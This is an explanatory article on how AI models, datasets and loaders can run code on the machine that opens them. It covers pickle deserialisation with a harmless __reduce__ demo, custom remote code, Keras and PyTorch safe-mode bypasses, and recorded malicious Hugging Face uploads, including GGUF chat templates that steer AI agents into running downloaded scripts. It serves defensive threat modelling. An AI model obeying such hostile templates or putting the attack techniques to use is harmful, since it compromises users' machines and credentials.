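# Treating AI models, datasets, notebooks and evaluation harnesses as code that can attack the machine that opens them

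## How a file treated as data comes to run code

People who build AI systems download models and datasets that others have published, share notebooks and test sets with colleagues, and copy the code that puts a model into service. An AI artifact is any file or bundle that people make or exchange in this work. Most artifacts look like data, and most people open them as they would open a spreadsheet. But many artifacts can make the program that opens them run commands with all of that program's permissions. Anyone who writes a threat model (an account of who might attack a system, and how) therefore has to decide which artifacts to include.

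### What one line of Python does

A trained model is mostly a large collection of numbers called weights, which training adjusts until the model does its task. A language model may have billions of them. The weights are useless without a description of the calculation they belong to, so a model also comes with a configuration file, usually a short text file named `config.json`, which records details such as the kind of model, the number of layers and the size of the vocabulary. A model hub is a public site where people publish these files for others to download. The best known is Hugging Face, which suffered an intrusion in July 2026 and by its own count hosts over 2 million models and 1.5 million datasets.

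A loader is the program or library function that opens an artifact and turns it into something usable. In Transformers, Hugging Face's own library, one line does it, after an import:

```python
from transformers import AutoModelForCausalLM
model = AutoModelForCausalLM.from_pretrained("your-org/your-model")
```

According to Hugging Face's *Loading models*, the function in the second line downloads the configuration and the weights, and uses the configuration to pick the model's Python class. It then builds the model with random weights and replaces them with the ones in the weights file. If the repository has weights in safetensors, a format that holds only numbers and their labels, the function loads those. PyTorch, the underlying framework, traditionally stored weights in pickle, Python's own object format, which Hugging Face calls insecure.

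When a user loads a model by name, files written by a stranger determine which class the loader uses and what it reads next. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (2026) compares this with ordinary software distribution and notes that, unlike source code, people load a model file through a framework without inspecting it. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) separates code-based formats, which store program objects directly, from data-based formats, which only describe the model's structure. It also distinguishes files that can restore the whole model from files that hold only the weights. A weights-only file is safer to open, but the user then has to get the model's code from somewhere else, and is still at risk if that source is untrustworthy.

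### Five routes from opening a file to harm

Programs keep their working data as objects in memory, and *deserialisation* means rebuilding those objects from a stored file. Some formats store only values, but a pickle file stores instructions that the loader carries out. If one instruction is to call Python's print function on the word "hello", the loader prints "hello" while it is still rebuilding the model. MITRE's *Corrupt AI Model*, an entry in a catalogue of attack techniques, describes how an attacker can deliberately damage such a file so that loading fails and a scanner (a tool that inspects artifacts without loading them) cannot parse it. The malicious instructions may still run before the failure, so a model that produces an error when opened may already have run code.

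*Custom code* runs more openly, from Python files published with the model. Some models need calculations that no standard library contains. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a new positional encoding, which marks where each word stands in a text. The publisher of such a model has to include the Python that applies the encoding, or every user would have to write it themselves. The loader imports the Python files along with the weights, and importing a Python file runs the statements in it. If the first line of a file called `modeling_demo.py` prints "hello", the word appears as soon as the loader imports the file, even if nobody goes on to use the model. The `auto_map` entry in `config.json` points to the Python files, and the user permits the import by setting `trust_remote_code=True`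 (jifengwu2k, *Hugging Face Model Repositories*, 2026).

*Expressions in templates or configuration* can also cause harm. A chat template is a text with gaps, which a template engine fills with the user's messages before the model reads them. Such engines can usually do small calculations too, so a template with 7 × 7 in a gap produces the text "49". This is harmless and often useful, but it becomes template injection when an attacker supplies the expression and the engine lets it reach Python objects unrelated to formatting text.

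Configuration files have a similar weakness. Even a file that contains no code can cause code to run if the loader looks up a function named in the file and calls it. Digregorio and colleagues found this in Keras, a widely used machine-learning library. A Keras model file contains a `config.json`, which is plain structured text. By altering it, they could make the loader import a function of their choice and run it during loading, despite a "safe mode" meant to prevent this. The case could also be classed as deserialisation, since the loader was rebuilding an object when it ran the function. Keras 3.9 restricted the imports to a short list of trusted modules.

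*References to outside files* need no code. Some data formats allow a file to hold a path in place of data, and the loader follows the path. If a data file gives `../notes.txt` as the location of its values, a loader that doesn't check the path will return the text of your notes as if it were training data. This does damage when an attacker can see the result, for example in a public preview, a log or a model that someone later publishes. References can also point to other artifacts. *PAIT TMT 301*, an entry in the security company Palo Alto Networks' list of threats, describes libraries whose configuration files name a base model on which the downloaded model depends. Checking only the downloaded model's files therefore misses the base model, which will also load.

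The last route is a *memory error in the parser*, the part of a loader that reads the raw bytes. Many parsers are written in C or C++, which leave the programmer to check that data fits the memory set aside for it. If a file declares ten numbers but supplies twenty, a parser that skips this check can write the extra numbers over neighbouring memory, which usually crashes the program. An attacker who controls exactly what is written there may be able to take over the program. Even a format that stores only numbers is exposed to this, because a parser still has to read them.

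A model file can do harm after it has been opened. Palo Alto Networks distinguish code that runs when the model loads from code that runs only when someone uses the model to produce an answer. A test that only opens and closes the file checks only for the first kind.

### Why the code inherits so much

Every process on a computer runs under an account. Its *service identity* is that account together with the credentials and permissions it holds, and its *reach* is everything that this identity can read, change or contact. When a process requests a file or a network connection, the operating system checks the identity of the process but does not distinguish the programmer's own code from code in a model that arrived five minutes ago. Python does not separate them either. Code that a loader starts runs in the same process as the rest of the program and shares its memory and environment variables,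 where many teams keep their access keys. That code therefore has the program's service identity and reach without having to break into anything.

Siddiq and colleagues correctly write that custom code runs with the same privileges as any other local Python process. Elsewhere in the study they refer to "full system privileges", which is true only if the process runs as an administrator. The difference matters because a defender can control what the process is able to reach. If a student opens a hostile model on a laptop that holds no keys and nothing of value, the attacker gains only the laptop. A company's training job might open the same file under an account that can read customer records and write to the store from which every production server fetches its models, and the attacker would then gain that access too. The two cases therefore need different threat models.

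Internal files also deserve suspicion, because the program that loads a file may have more permissions than the person who wrote it. NHIMG, an industry group concerned with the accounts that software uses, describes a contributor with few permissions who plants code in a shared artifact, which a build system with many permissions later loads. NHIMG's page is general guidance and gives no count of such cases, but the attack is possible because operating systems run loaded code with the permissions of the process that loads it.

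In the threat model of Digregorio and colleagues, the attacker can write and distribute an artifact but has no prior access to the victim's machine and cannot change its settings. The attacker gains access when the victim opens the file. Siddiq and colleagues describe three ways the file might reach the victim. The attacker can copy a reputable model, alter its code and publish the result as an improved version, hijack a trusted publisher's account, or tamper with a model on its way to the user, for instance in a mirror or a local cache. They add that some authors publish insecure code without bad intent.

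### Four effects that put an artifact in the threat model

Not every file in an AI project needs the same attention. An artifact belongs in the threat model if opening or using it can change any of the following:

- **Runtime behaviour**: what the surrounding program does. Code from a model file might replace one of the program's functions in memory, so that a check which used to fail now passes.
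- **Dependencies**: which software the program relies on, and in which versions. The code might install a package or swap a library for an older release with known holes.
- **Credentials**: which keys, tokens and passwords exist and who holds them. Copying a key counts, since afterwards a stranger can use it.
- **Infrastructure state**: what exists outside the process, such as stored files, cloud machines, permissions and the configuration of build pipelines.

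*Malicious AI Models Undermine Software Supply-Chain Security* gives examples of all four effects. A hostile model loaded in an automated build system could silently change environment variables, dependencies and pipeline configuration. It could also switch a critical library to an insecure version and steal API keys and other credentials from a development environment. The article presents these as possibilities and does not measure how often they occur. Possibility is enough for deciding what to include, because if a loader runs arbitrary code, which of the four effects follow depends on what the process can access.

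Deleting a malicious file is a poor way to clean up, because its effects readily lead to others that can outlast it. A stolen key lets the attacker change infrastructure from outside long after the process that opened the model has ended. A dependency that the model installed can remain after someone deletes the model, and MITRE's *Malicious Package* warns that such packages may behave just as the user expects.

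### The MITRE ATLAS definition

MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a public catalogue of how attackers target AI systems. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, explain that traditional security models remain essential but do not fully capture the attack paths that AI introduces. The catalogue's entry on malicious artifacts, *AI Artifacts*, is the standard statement of the risk. It describes attackers who introduce a model, dataset or other artifact containing "embedded malware or other malicious commands", which may lead to "full system compromise". The entry adds that model registries and data stores often hold these artifacts, so one artifact may affect many systems. It also says that the malicious content may run because of an unsafe storage format such as pickle, or through scripts and notebooks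 in the same bundle.

The definition covers a broad range of artifacts, since MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) elsewhere counts training and test data, configurations, parameters and even the software for training and deploying models as artifacts. It is narrower about mechanisms, and mentions deserialisation and bundled code but not template expressions, outside references or parser errors. A team that copies its list into a threat model will miss those routes. "Full system compromise" is the worst case because, as with "full system privileges", the outcome depends on what the process was allowed to do.

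ATLAS grades techniques as Feasible, Demonstrated or Realized, in rising order of evidence. It grades the use of malicious artifacts to take over a machine as only Feasible, but the publishing of poisoned models as Realized. Digregorio and colleagues cite monitoring that found 91 malicious models on Hugging Face within three months. These findings are consistent, because the presence of hostile models on a hub shows that people publish them, but not that a particular victim opened one and lost control of a machine. The cited monitoring also looked for known abuses of deserialisation, so it provides little evidence of how common the other routes are.

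### Code that runs and answers that are wrong

Security writing often also uses "malicious model" for a model whose behaviour an attacker has changed. In the technique MITRE's ATLAS calls *Poison AI Model*, the attacker changes the weights, directly or through the training data, so that the model behaves differently, perhaps only on one subject. The loader reads the changed weights as numbers, as it should, and no foreign code runs. In *Embed Malware*, an attacker hides code in the model file, and the model may still work as expected. The two are easy to confuse because ATLAS places both under *Manipulate AI Model*.

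A model that sorts customer reviews into good and bad could be attacked in two ways. Poisoning may make it call every complaint about one company a good review, without affecting the machine it runs on. Code hidden in its file may copy the company's cloud keys to a stranger as the model loads, even if the model sorts every review correctly. Testing the model's answers could expose the poisoning but would not find the code. Converting the weights to safetensors would remove the code but keep the poisoned weights. Datasets can also contain either kind of attack, as false examples that mislead training or as a script or reference that acts when someone opens the dataset.

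Poisoning and code that runs on opening need different defences. Against poisoning, teams vet the sources of their training data and test how the model behaves. In February 2024 nccdavid, in *Analyzing AI Application Threat Models*, advised developers to validate a model's outputs and to deny the model access to anything an attacker should not have. Against code that runs on opening, teams choose the format and loader carefully, inspect the file beforehand and limit what the process can access. The two threats can overlap. Code that runs in the process can overwrite the weights and corrupt the model's answers, and if an application lets a model issue commands, a poisoned answer can cause a command to run. Changing the file format cannot prevent the second problem, because the application gave the model's output that power.

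## Listing the artifacts and what each one can reach

An inventory for a threat model works better if it lists loads rather than files. Each row names an artifact, the loader that opens it and the account the loader runs under. A weights file that two accounts load gets two rows, because the accounts may have access to different things.

### How to fill in a row

Searching the team's own code for functions such as `from_pretrained` and `torch.load` finds most of the places where it loads an artifact. The search should also cover `trust_remote_code` and `trust_repo`, a similar setting that Siddiq and colleagues also studied. Scheduled jobs and build pipelines should be checked separately because they often call a loader through a script that nobody has reviewed recently. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025) divides the attack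 surface of AI systems into models, data, software infrastructure, run-time environments and hardware. A draft inventory that lists only models and data has probably missed the packages and container images that both depend on.

For each load, the team records the answers to five questions:

1. Who can write the artifact? Count everyone who can change its bytes between the author and the loader, including the administrator of a mirror and anyone with write access to the folder that holds a copy.
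2. Which loader opens it, and in which version? In June 2026 Pluto Security, a security company, disclosed a flaw in the Transformers library that let a model's configuration file run code during an ordinary load, even with `trust_remote_code=False`, according to SiliconANGLE's *Critical Hugging Face Transformers flaw ran attacker code* (2026). Only some versions have the flaw. The age of the file can matter too: Smith and Ingram note that Keras falls back on old, vulnerable code when a model file comes from version 2.12 or earlier.
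3. By which of the five routes could it act: deserialisation, custom code, expressions in templates or configuration, references to outside files, or a memory error in the parser? A route counts as open until someone can say why it is closed.
4. Under which service identity does the loader run? Check this on the running system, because the documentation may describe an account that someone meant to create and never did.
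5. What does that identity reach? Go by the permissions that a credential carries, whatever the purpose for which someone issued it. Hawkins, in *Becoming the trainer*, an account of attacks that IBM's security testers carried out for clients, reports that environment variables on training machines frequently hold credentials for other systems, such as the company's data stores.

An artifact gets a row in the threat model if it could affect runtime behaviour, dependencies, credentials or infrastructure state, regardless of likelihood at this stage. Almost any parser could have a memory error, so a team that applies this rule strictly will list most of the files that its programs open. A long list is tolerable because each row takes only a few minutes to write and the ranking by reach shows which rows deserve more time.

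### A nightly benchmark job

Suppose a company runs a nightly job that downloads newly published models from Hugging Face, benchmarks each one and publishes the scores. The job starts from a container image, a package of files that includes Python, the libraries and the evaluation harness (the software that loads a model and test data, runs the tests and computes the scores). A training job at the company uses the same image.

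The benchmark job has a write token for the company's repositories on the hub so that it can publish. Its cloud role, a set of permissions, lets it start machines and write to the storage bucket where the production servers get their models. New models often need custom code, so the team has set `trust_remote_code=True`. A task file defines the wording of the questions and the scoring. A separate, older script downloads the dataset under a storage account that has no hub token and can write only to a folder of test questions.

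| Rank | Artifact | Who can write it | Loader | Open routes | Service identity | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Container image | Publishers of the base image and of every package in it; staff who can replace the image | Container engine | Custom code (the image consists of programs) | Benchmark account and training account | All that the benchmark job reaches, plus the training data |
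| 2= | Custom code | Anyone with a hub account | Python import, called by Transformers | Custom code | Benchmark account | Hub repositories, model bucket, cloud machines |
| 2= | Weights | Anyone with a hub account | Transformers and PyTorch | Deserialisation if the file is pickle; memory error | Benchmark account | Hub repositories, model bucket, cloud machines |
| 2= | Configuration | Anyone with a hub account | Transformers | Expressions or function names; references to other models | Benchmark account | Hub repositories, model bucket, cloud machines |
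| 2= | Task file | Maintainers of the benchmark | Evaluation harness | Expressions; custom code; outside references | Benchmark account | Hub repositories, model bucket, cloud machines |
| 6 | Dataset | Publisher of the dataset | Dataset library | Outside references; custom code; memory error | Storage account | Folder of test questions |

Four rows tie for second place because the job opens all four artifacts under one account. Converting every weights file from pickle to safetensors would close one route in one row, but a hostile configuration file would still reach the production bucket. Using separate accounts for loading and publishing would change four rows at once. It makes sense to order the work on tied rows by how many people could write to each artifact, since anyone can open a hub account and upload a model, while a change to the task file has to get past the benchmark's maintainers.

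The reach column should also list what an attacker could do with each credential. With the hub token, an attacker could replace models that the company publishes, and its users would load the replacements unsuspectingly. With write access to the bucket, the attacker could plant a file that the production servers later open under a different account, perhaps one with more privileges. The dataset row ranks last, but someone who can alter the test questions can still invalidate every score.

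Several of these rows match recorded cases. *Malicious ML Model Report* (Ali, 2026) describes opening two weights files from a Hugging Face repository in a controlled setting. Loading them with `torch.load()` started shell commands that read sensitive files, collected environment variables and connected to outside servers. In the nightly job, those variables would include the hub token. Hugging Face had already flagged the repository as unsafe when Ali reported it in May 2026, but anyone could still download it, and an automated job will ignore such a flag unless somebody has written a check for it. For the configuration row, *Hugging Face Vulnerability Allows Remote Code Execution* (Underhill, 2026) lists cloud credentials, SSH keys (used to log in to other machines) and API tokens among the things the Transformers flaw could expose.

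The container image example dates from late 2022, when attackers uploaded a package called `torchtriton` to Python's public package index. It had the same name as a component that PyTorch's nightly releases fetched from PyTorch's own index. Smith and Ingram explain that the public index took precedence during installation, so users received the attackers' version, which sent out usernames, environment variables and files from the home directory. An image built from those releases while the attackers' package was available would have contained it.

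### How often people find hostile artifacts

The largest recent count comes from Malspark, a security project. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports a scan on 26 November 2026 of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. The scan found five hostile repositories from two accounts, with 2,428 downloads by the following day. All five held models in GGUF, a format popular with people who run language models on their own computers. Düzgün also released a tool that checks such files, without running them, for suspicious chat templates and bytes hidden behind the model data.

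None of the five models attacks a loader in the table's sense. Two contain a Windows trojan in a part of the file that loaders never read, and their chat template makes the model print a command to start it. The other three use the template to get AI agents to download and run a script. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) points out that the trojan is inert until somebody runs the printed command. The nightly job could therefore have loaded all five without harm, provided that nothing in its benchmark runs commands that a model writes.

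The campaign that Pluto Security uncovered a month earlier fits the nightly job much better. According to Antipov's (2026) summary in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену*, the company found 31 hostile repositories under seven accounts, in two waves that began in September 2026. The attacker presented them as small test versions of Qwen2, a well-known language model, and aimed them at owners of GPU servers. The repositories relied on custom code, and once a user had allowed it, the hostile program started before any model loaded. The most popular repository contained no model, only a script that installed a cryptocurrency miner. Some versions also opened a back door.

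That one repository had 28,412 downloads by 28 October, out of more than 32,000 for the whole campaign. Hugging Face's automatic scanners had raised no alarm. Pluto Security warns that the number of downloads is not the number of infected servers. It estimates that the attacker's main wallet received about $5,000, which suggests a modest operation.

Counts of hostile models depend heavily on how "hostile" is defined. In early 2024 the security firm JFrog found roughly 100 uploads on Hugging Face that did something hidden and unwanted when loaded, according to an Ars Technica article reposted by l33tdawg (2024). JFrog considered only 10 "truly malicious". Most of the others looked like harmless demonstrations by researchers or curious users. The count that Digregorio and colleagues cite isn't comparable with either number, or with Malspark's five, because the searches were for different things.

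### Whether a rate this low matters

Five in 3,273,389 is about one repository in 655,000, and an engineer with a long backlog may reasonably ask why that deserves an inventory. If someone loads *n* repositories drawn at random, and a share *p* of all repositories is hostile, the chance of meeting at least one is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* = 5/3,273,389 and *n* = 10,000, this comes to about 1.5%. For a person who loads twenty models a year, it is about 0.003%, which is less likely than other problems that person faces. If the nightly job loaded 1,000 models a night, it would load 365,000 in a year, and the same formula gives about 43%.

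These figures assume that the scan found every hostile repository and that people load models at random, and neither assumption is safe. Düzgün describes checks for GGUF files, and a scan built on them would miss a hostile pickle or Python file. Faisal reports that 226,310 of the scanned repositories held GGUF models. If the same five cases should be measured against only those repositories, loading 10,000 of them at random gives about a 20% chance of loading at least one that is hostile, thirteen times the first estimate.

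Some hostile files also go unnoticed for a long time. Help Net Security's *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub* (2025) describes two pickle-based models that apparently stayed up for more than eight months before researchers spotted them. Pluto Security found the first wave of fake Qwen2 models because the attacker had left backup files in a test account, so a more careful attacker might still be undetected.

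A count taken on a single day also misses artifacts the hub has already removed and those uploaded later. TechRadar's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages* describes a wave of pages that JFrog found days after Malspark's scan. The attackers had created at least 201 model repositories, with most of the activity on 29 and 30 November. Some repositories were empty and others showed pages meant to lead visitors to malware elsewhere, so they don't belong in a count of artifacts that attack loaders, but they show how fast a hub's contents can change.

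Attackers choose names that people will look for, so it is a weak assumption that users pick repositories at random. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes a repository that posed as OpenAI's Privacy Filter, a newly released model for finding personal data in text, and was among the top trending repositories on Hugging Face in May 2026. The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026) reports about 244,000 downloads within 18 hours, a number that the attackers probably inflated to make the copy look trustworthy. The malware ran only if the user followed the instructions to run a script, which many people would do for a model that seemed to come from OpenAI.

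The nightly job is also exposed because it downloads new models before anyone has had time to examine them. According to *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face*, another fake Qwen2 model went up on 27 March 2026 and its discoverer reported it on 30 March, so a nightly job would have had two or three chances to load it before then. By Faisal's dates, all five of Malspark's repositories appeared between 21 and 24 November. A job that downloaded every new model that week would have downloaded all five, so the 1.5% does not apply to it.

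The figure is probably too high for many other users. Someone who loads the same few models from established publishers, and checks that the repository is the publisher's own, rarely uses the part of the hub where hostile uploads collect. To reach that user, an attacker would have to take over the publisher's account or tamper with the file in transit. A hostile download may also do no harm, as with the GGUF trojan on a computer that doesn't run Windows.

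So the objection holds for a careful person with a short list of models, but not for automated jobs that load whatever is new. The published rate doesn't help much with ranking the rows in either case. A company can look up exactly what its benchmark account is allowed to write to, but the estimate of how often that account loads a hostile file went from 1.5% to 20% when the denominator changed.

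### Rows that go missing

Teams often leave the artifacts they made themselves out of the inventory. In two of Hawkins's scenarios, the testers replaced a pickle file belonging to a model in a client's own registry (the catalogue of models ready for use), and their code would run when the client deployed the model. They needed stolen credentials to do this, so the technique helps an intruder who already has some access to get further. On SageMaker, Amazon's machine-learning platform, those credentials needed only read access to the platform and write access to the storage behind it. Anyone with write access to that storage can change the model, so an inventory that lists only the registry's administrators as possible writers would be incomplete.

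A team that lists its models by their address on the hub will overlook copies in the shared cache, in backups and on other services where colleagues have put them. Hugging Face had disabled all five of Malspark's repositories by 29 November, but KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) reports that one of the files was still available that day on Ollama, another service for sharing models, where the page showed 173 downloads. Its SHA-256 hash, a fingerprint computed from the contents, matched that of the hostile file. KIberblick also notes that a takedown does not remove files already on readers' disks.

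Searching by hash finds only exact copies. Converting a model to another format changes its hash but may keep the hostile template. Copies with the same model name can also differ depending on when they were downloaded. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) notes that downloads of the two trojan models from before 26 November contain the trojan but not the template that triggers it. The inventory therefore needs the hash of each machine's copy.

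The other common gap is the automated load that nobody is responsible for. NHIMG cites *State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* as finding that 59% of the machines compromised in one major 2025 supply-chain attack were CI/CD runners, which build and test software automatically, rather than personal workstations. The figure is second-hand and covers a single attack, but it fits what Hawkins describes. Training environments commonly fetch updated code from a repository and run it without anyone reviewing it, so his testers could change a project file and wait for the environment to run it.

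It helps to add an owner column naming someone who would notice if the job misbehaved and has the right to stop it. In the fake Qwen2 campaign, Pluto Security saw nine machines, apparently from one computing cluster, start mining at the same moment and stop about six minutes later, possibly because an administrator had stepped in. Stopping the miner would not have been enough, since a back door might remain. Antipov passes on the advice to replace every credential the affected machine could use, and a complete row for that load would already list them.

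## Model weights: choosing a file format and a loader

The publisher's choice of file format and the user's choice of loader determine how much a weights file can do to the machine that opens it. A pickle file can call any function that Python can import, while a safetensors file can only supply numbers. The other common formats fall between these two, and some that look like plain data can do more than their users expect.

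### How a pickle file runs

A pickle file is a program for a small stack machine, which *PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) calls the Pickle Machine. A stack is a pile of values where the machine adds and removes items only at the top. The loader goes through the file's instructions in order, and most of them just put a number, a piece of text or an empty list on the stack. But `GLOBAL` and `STACK_GLOBAL` import a function or class named in the file and put it on the stack. `REDUCE` takes a function and its arguments off the stack, calls the function and puts the result back. At `STOP`, the loader returns the top value.

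Python has these instructions because stored values are not always enough to rebuild an object. An object that keeps a file open, for example, has to open that file again. A class can therefore define a method called `__reduce__`, which names a function and its arguments, and pickle writes both into the saved file. The class below uses this to print a word:

```python
import pickle

class Greeting:
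    def __reduce__(self):
        return (print, ("hello",))

data = pickle.dumps(Greeting())   # write the file's bytes
pickle.loads(data)                # read them: prints "hello"
```

Apart from some bookkeeping, the last line does the following:

| Instruction | What the loader does | Stack afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Two text instructions | Puts the names of a module and a function on the stack | "builtins", "print" |
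| `STACK_GLOBAL` | Imports the module and looks up the function | the function `print` |
| Text instruction | Puts the argument on the stack | `print`, "hello" |
| `TUPLE1` | Wraps the argument in a list of arguments | `print`, ("hello",) |
| `REDUCE` | Calls `print("hello")` and keeps the result | None |
| `STOP` | Returns the top of the stack | empty |

The file doesn't contain the class `Greeting`. Its author used the class to create the file, but loading the file requires only `print`, which comes with every copy of Python. `print` returns nothing, so a program that expected a model will fail, but only after the word appears on the screen. An attacker would name a function that runs shell commands instead of `print`.

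PyTorch's *Security Policy* states that "Pytorch models are programs". According to PyTorch's *Serialization semantics*, `torch.save` writes a ZIP archive that holds a pickle file, `data.pkl`, and a folder with the blocks of numbers. The instructions in `data.pkl` rebuild the model's objects and connect each one to its block. These instructions can include a function call before the first reference to a weight. Wherever the call appears, the program loading the file receives the model only after the final instruction, `STOP`, so any check on the loaded model comes too late to prevent the call.

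Pickle is convenient because it can store almost any Python object, so a researcher can save a half-trained model with its settings and custom classes in one line. PyTorch made it the official format in 2018, and much of the field followed, according to *The Art of Hide and Seek* by Liu, Meng and colleagues (2025). They traced the loading functions of popular libraries and found 22 paths that end up calling pickle, across NumPy, Joblib, PyTorch, TensorFlow/Keras and NeMo. Existing scanners missed 19 of them. A team that searches its code only for `torch.load` will therefore overlook some of its pickle files, such as compressed Joblib files or old NumPy arrays.

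### PyTorch's restricted mode

With the argument `weights_only=True`, `torch.load` reads a pickle file using a restricted unpickler. PyTorch introduced the option in version 1.13 in late 2022, and PyTorch's *Add `weights_only` option to `torch.load`* shows that it was off by default.

The restricted machine still has `GLOBAL` and `REDUCE`, but it looks up each name in a list of permitted names and imports nothing for the file. According to comments in PyTorch's *_weights_only_unpickler.py*, which implements this machine, the list mainly contains functions that rebuild tensors (arrays of numbers), plus a few simple containers. Users can add classes and functions to the list, but PyTorch blocks anything from `os` or `sys`, two modules that give access to the operating system, even if a user adds it. The hello file fails here with an error because `print` isn't on the list.

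PyTorch 2.6 made the restricted mode the default, unless the program passes its own pickle module to `torch.load`. *BC-Breaking Change*, mikaylagawarecki's announcement from late 2024, cites as one reason an attack at ByteDance, where an intern put code into model checkpoints (saved states of a model in training) to disrupt training on a large cluster. Because the attacker was an insider, a policy of loading only the company's own files would not have helped.

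The change broke some programs. Files that hold a plain `state_dict`, a table of weights by name, load as before, but files that hold the whole model object do not, and files with NumPy arrays or special kinds of tensor need additions to the list. The error message suggests running the load again with `weights_only=False`, which "will likely succeed", and warns that this can execute arbitrary code. The documentation recommends that setting for old checkpoints that contain a whole model, while the security policy forbids it for untrusted files. Using the setting makes sense if the user knows where the file came from, but a person with a deadline will probably try it before thinking about the source.

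#### Flaws in the restricted mode

OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025) disclosed in April 2025 that a model file could run commands even when loaded with `weights_only=True`. The flaw affected PyTorch 2.5.1 and earlier. Version 2.6.0 fixed it and also made the setting the default. OSV's *GHSA-53q9-r3pm-6pq6* (2025) points out that users had chosen the setting to be safe, so careful users had been exposed without knowing it.

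Its discoverer, Ji'an Zhou of Alibaba Cloud, later gave a talk with Lishuo Song about TorchScript, a PyTorch format that stores a model together with its calculation. Their *Safe Harbor or Hostile Waters* presents the setting as a protection that turned out to be unsafe. According to Conference Intel's *Unveiling the Hidden Perils of the TorchScript Engine in PyTorch*, a summary of the talk, PyTorch handled TorchScript files in a separate part of its code that did not use the restricted machine. That part has more than 2,000 built-in operators, two of which could write and read files. The speakers used this to run code through Transformers and vLLM, a popular program for serving language models. This is probably the flaw behind the April record, though the summary doesn't give its number.

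Another flaw, published in January 2026, was in the restricted machine. GCVE's *GHSA-63CW-57P8-FM3P* (2026) describes two missing checks. An instruction for adding an entry to a dictionary also worked on other kinds of object, and the number of elements a file declared could differ from the number it stored. Either could corrupt memory and perhaps let an attacker run code. PyTorch 2.10.0 has the fix. GCVE's *CVE-2026-24747* (2026) reproduces a 30 January assessment by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, that recorded no exploitation. In June 2026, Debian's *CVE-2026-24747* still listed the PyTorch packages in two releases of that Linux distribution as vulnerable, so installing PyTorch from the system's package manager could bring the flaw back.

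TorchScript is still a weak spot. Comparitech's *Is PyTorch's 'Safe' Loading Setting Actually Safe?* reports on a talk at Black Hat Asia 2026 whose speakers chained three steps to run code from a TorchScript file, again with the setting on.

A later version of PyTorch's *Serialization semantics* warns that `weights_only` mode doesn't stop a file from exhausting the machine's resources and may not prevent every memory error. The loaded objects can also cause memory errors afterwards. For example, a program may read or write outside the memory of a sparse tensor (one that stores only its non-zero values) if it doesn't check the positions that the file supplies for the tensor's entries.

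The mode is still useful because these attacks need a specially built file and a vulnerable version of PyTorch, whereas the hello file takes five lines to write and works on any version of Python. Anyone who has to load pickle weights should use PyTorch 2.10.0 or later and pass `weights_only=True` explicitly. Pickle is a powerful format and the mode only filters it, so a process that opens strangers' files this way still needs isolation.

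### Safetensors

Hugging Face released safetensors in September 2022 to get rid of the problem instead of filtering it. A file has three parts. The first eight bytes give the length of the header. The header is structured text that lists each tensor's name, number type, shape and position. The rest of the file is the numbers themselves. The header of a file with a single 2 × 2 tensor could look like this:

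```json
{"layer1.weight": {"dtype": "F32", "shape": [2, 2], "data_offsets": [0, 16]}}
```

Each `F32` number takes four bytes, so the tensor needs 2 × 2 × 4 = 16 bytes, which is exactly the length the offsets span. The loader can check this before it reads the data and refuse the file if the sizes don't match. It also rejects gaps and overlaps between tensors, which makes it harder to hide a second file in the tensor data.

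The format has no equivalent of `GLOBAL` or `REDUCE`. A tensor named "print" loads as a tensor with that name, because the loader has no rule for looking up a function by name. To run code, an attacker has to find a bug in the parser, and the parser does little. Kellas and colleagues call the format secure and cite independent audits. According to PyTorch's policy, the format offers the most safety but is the most restricted in what it can store.

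A safetensors file cannot hold a Python class, a tokenizer object or the whole state of an interrupted training run. The publisher of a model with an unusual architecture may therefore ship custom code next to the safe file.

### Keras, TorchScript and TensorFlow

Several formats store the model's computation along with its weights. This lets a company move a model to a server without copying the training code, but a format that can express more also lets an attacker do more.

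A Keras file describes the layers of a model. Most layers are standard parts with settings, but a Lambda layer holds a small Python function that the author wrote, perhaps one that divides every input by 255. Keras stores the compiled function inside the description. When someone loads the file, Keras rebuilds the function and may call it while connecting the layers. If the function also prints "hello", it could do so during loading and again each time the model produces an answer.

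Safe mode is meant to refuse such functions, but it has failed in more than one way. Digregorio and colleagues bypassed it with an altered configuration that needed no Lambda layer. Older releases of Keras 3 silently ignored the setting for files in HDF5, the earlier Keras format, so users who turned it on were not protected from those files. Opening a stranger's file calls for at least a patched version of Keras with safe mode explicitly on. It is better to build the layers from code that the team has read and load only the weights into them.

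TorchScript stores a model as a program in its own language, and the model can run without Python. The engine that runs it offers the 2,000 operators that Zhou and Song examined. To run a file from an outside source safely, a user would have to judge every operator the engine contains, which hardly any user can do.

TensorFlow's SavedModel format stores a model as a graph of operations. Some of these operations can read or write files, and a model's author can put them in the graph. For example, a model could write to a text file whenever somebody asks for a prediction. If the process running the model can write to a folder from which another program loads code, an attacker can use such an operation to get their own code run. Kellas and colleagues cite work by Zhu and colleagues on these operations in SavedModel, but know of no real attack that used them. A process that serves such models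 should have write access to as few places as possible.

### GGUF and errors in the parser

GGUF dates from August 2023 and was designed so that language models load and run fast on ordinary computers. A file contains settings, a list of tensors and their values. The format has no instruction to import or call anything, and Kellas and colleagues know of no dangerous operation in it. The settings include the model's chat template, which has its own risks, best discussed with those of configuration files.

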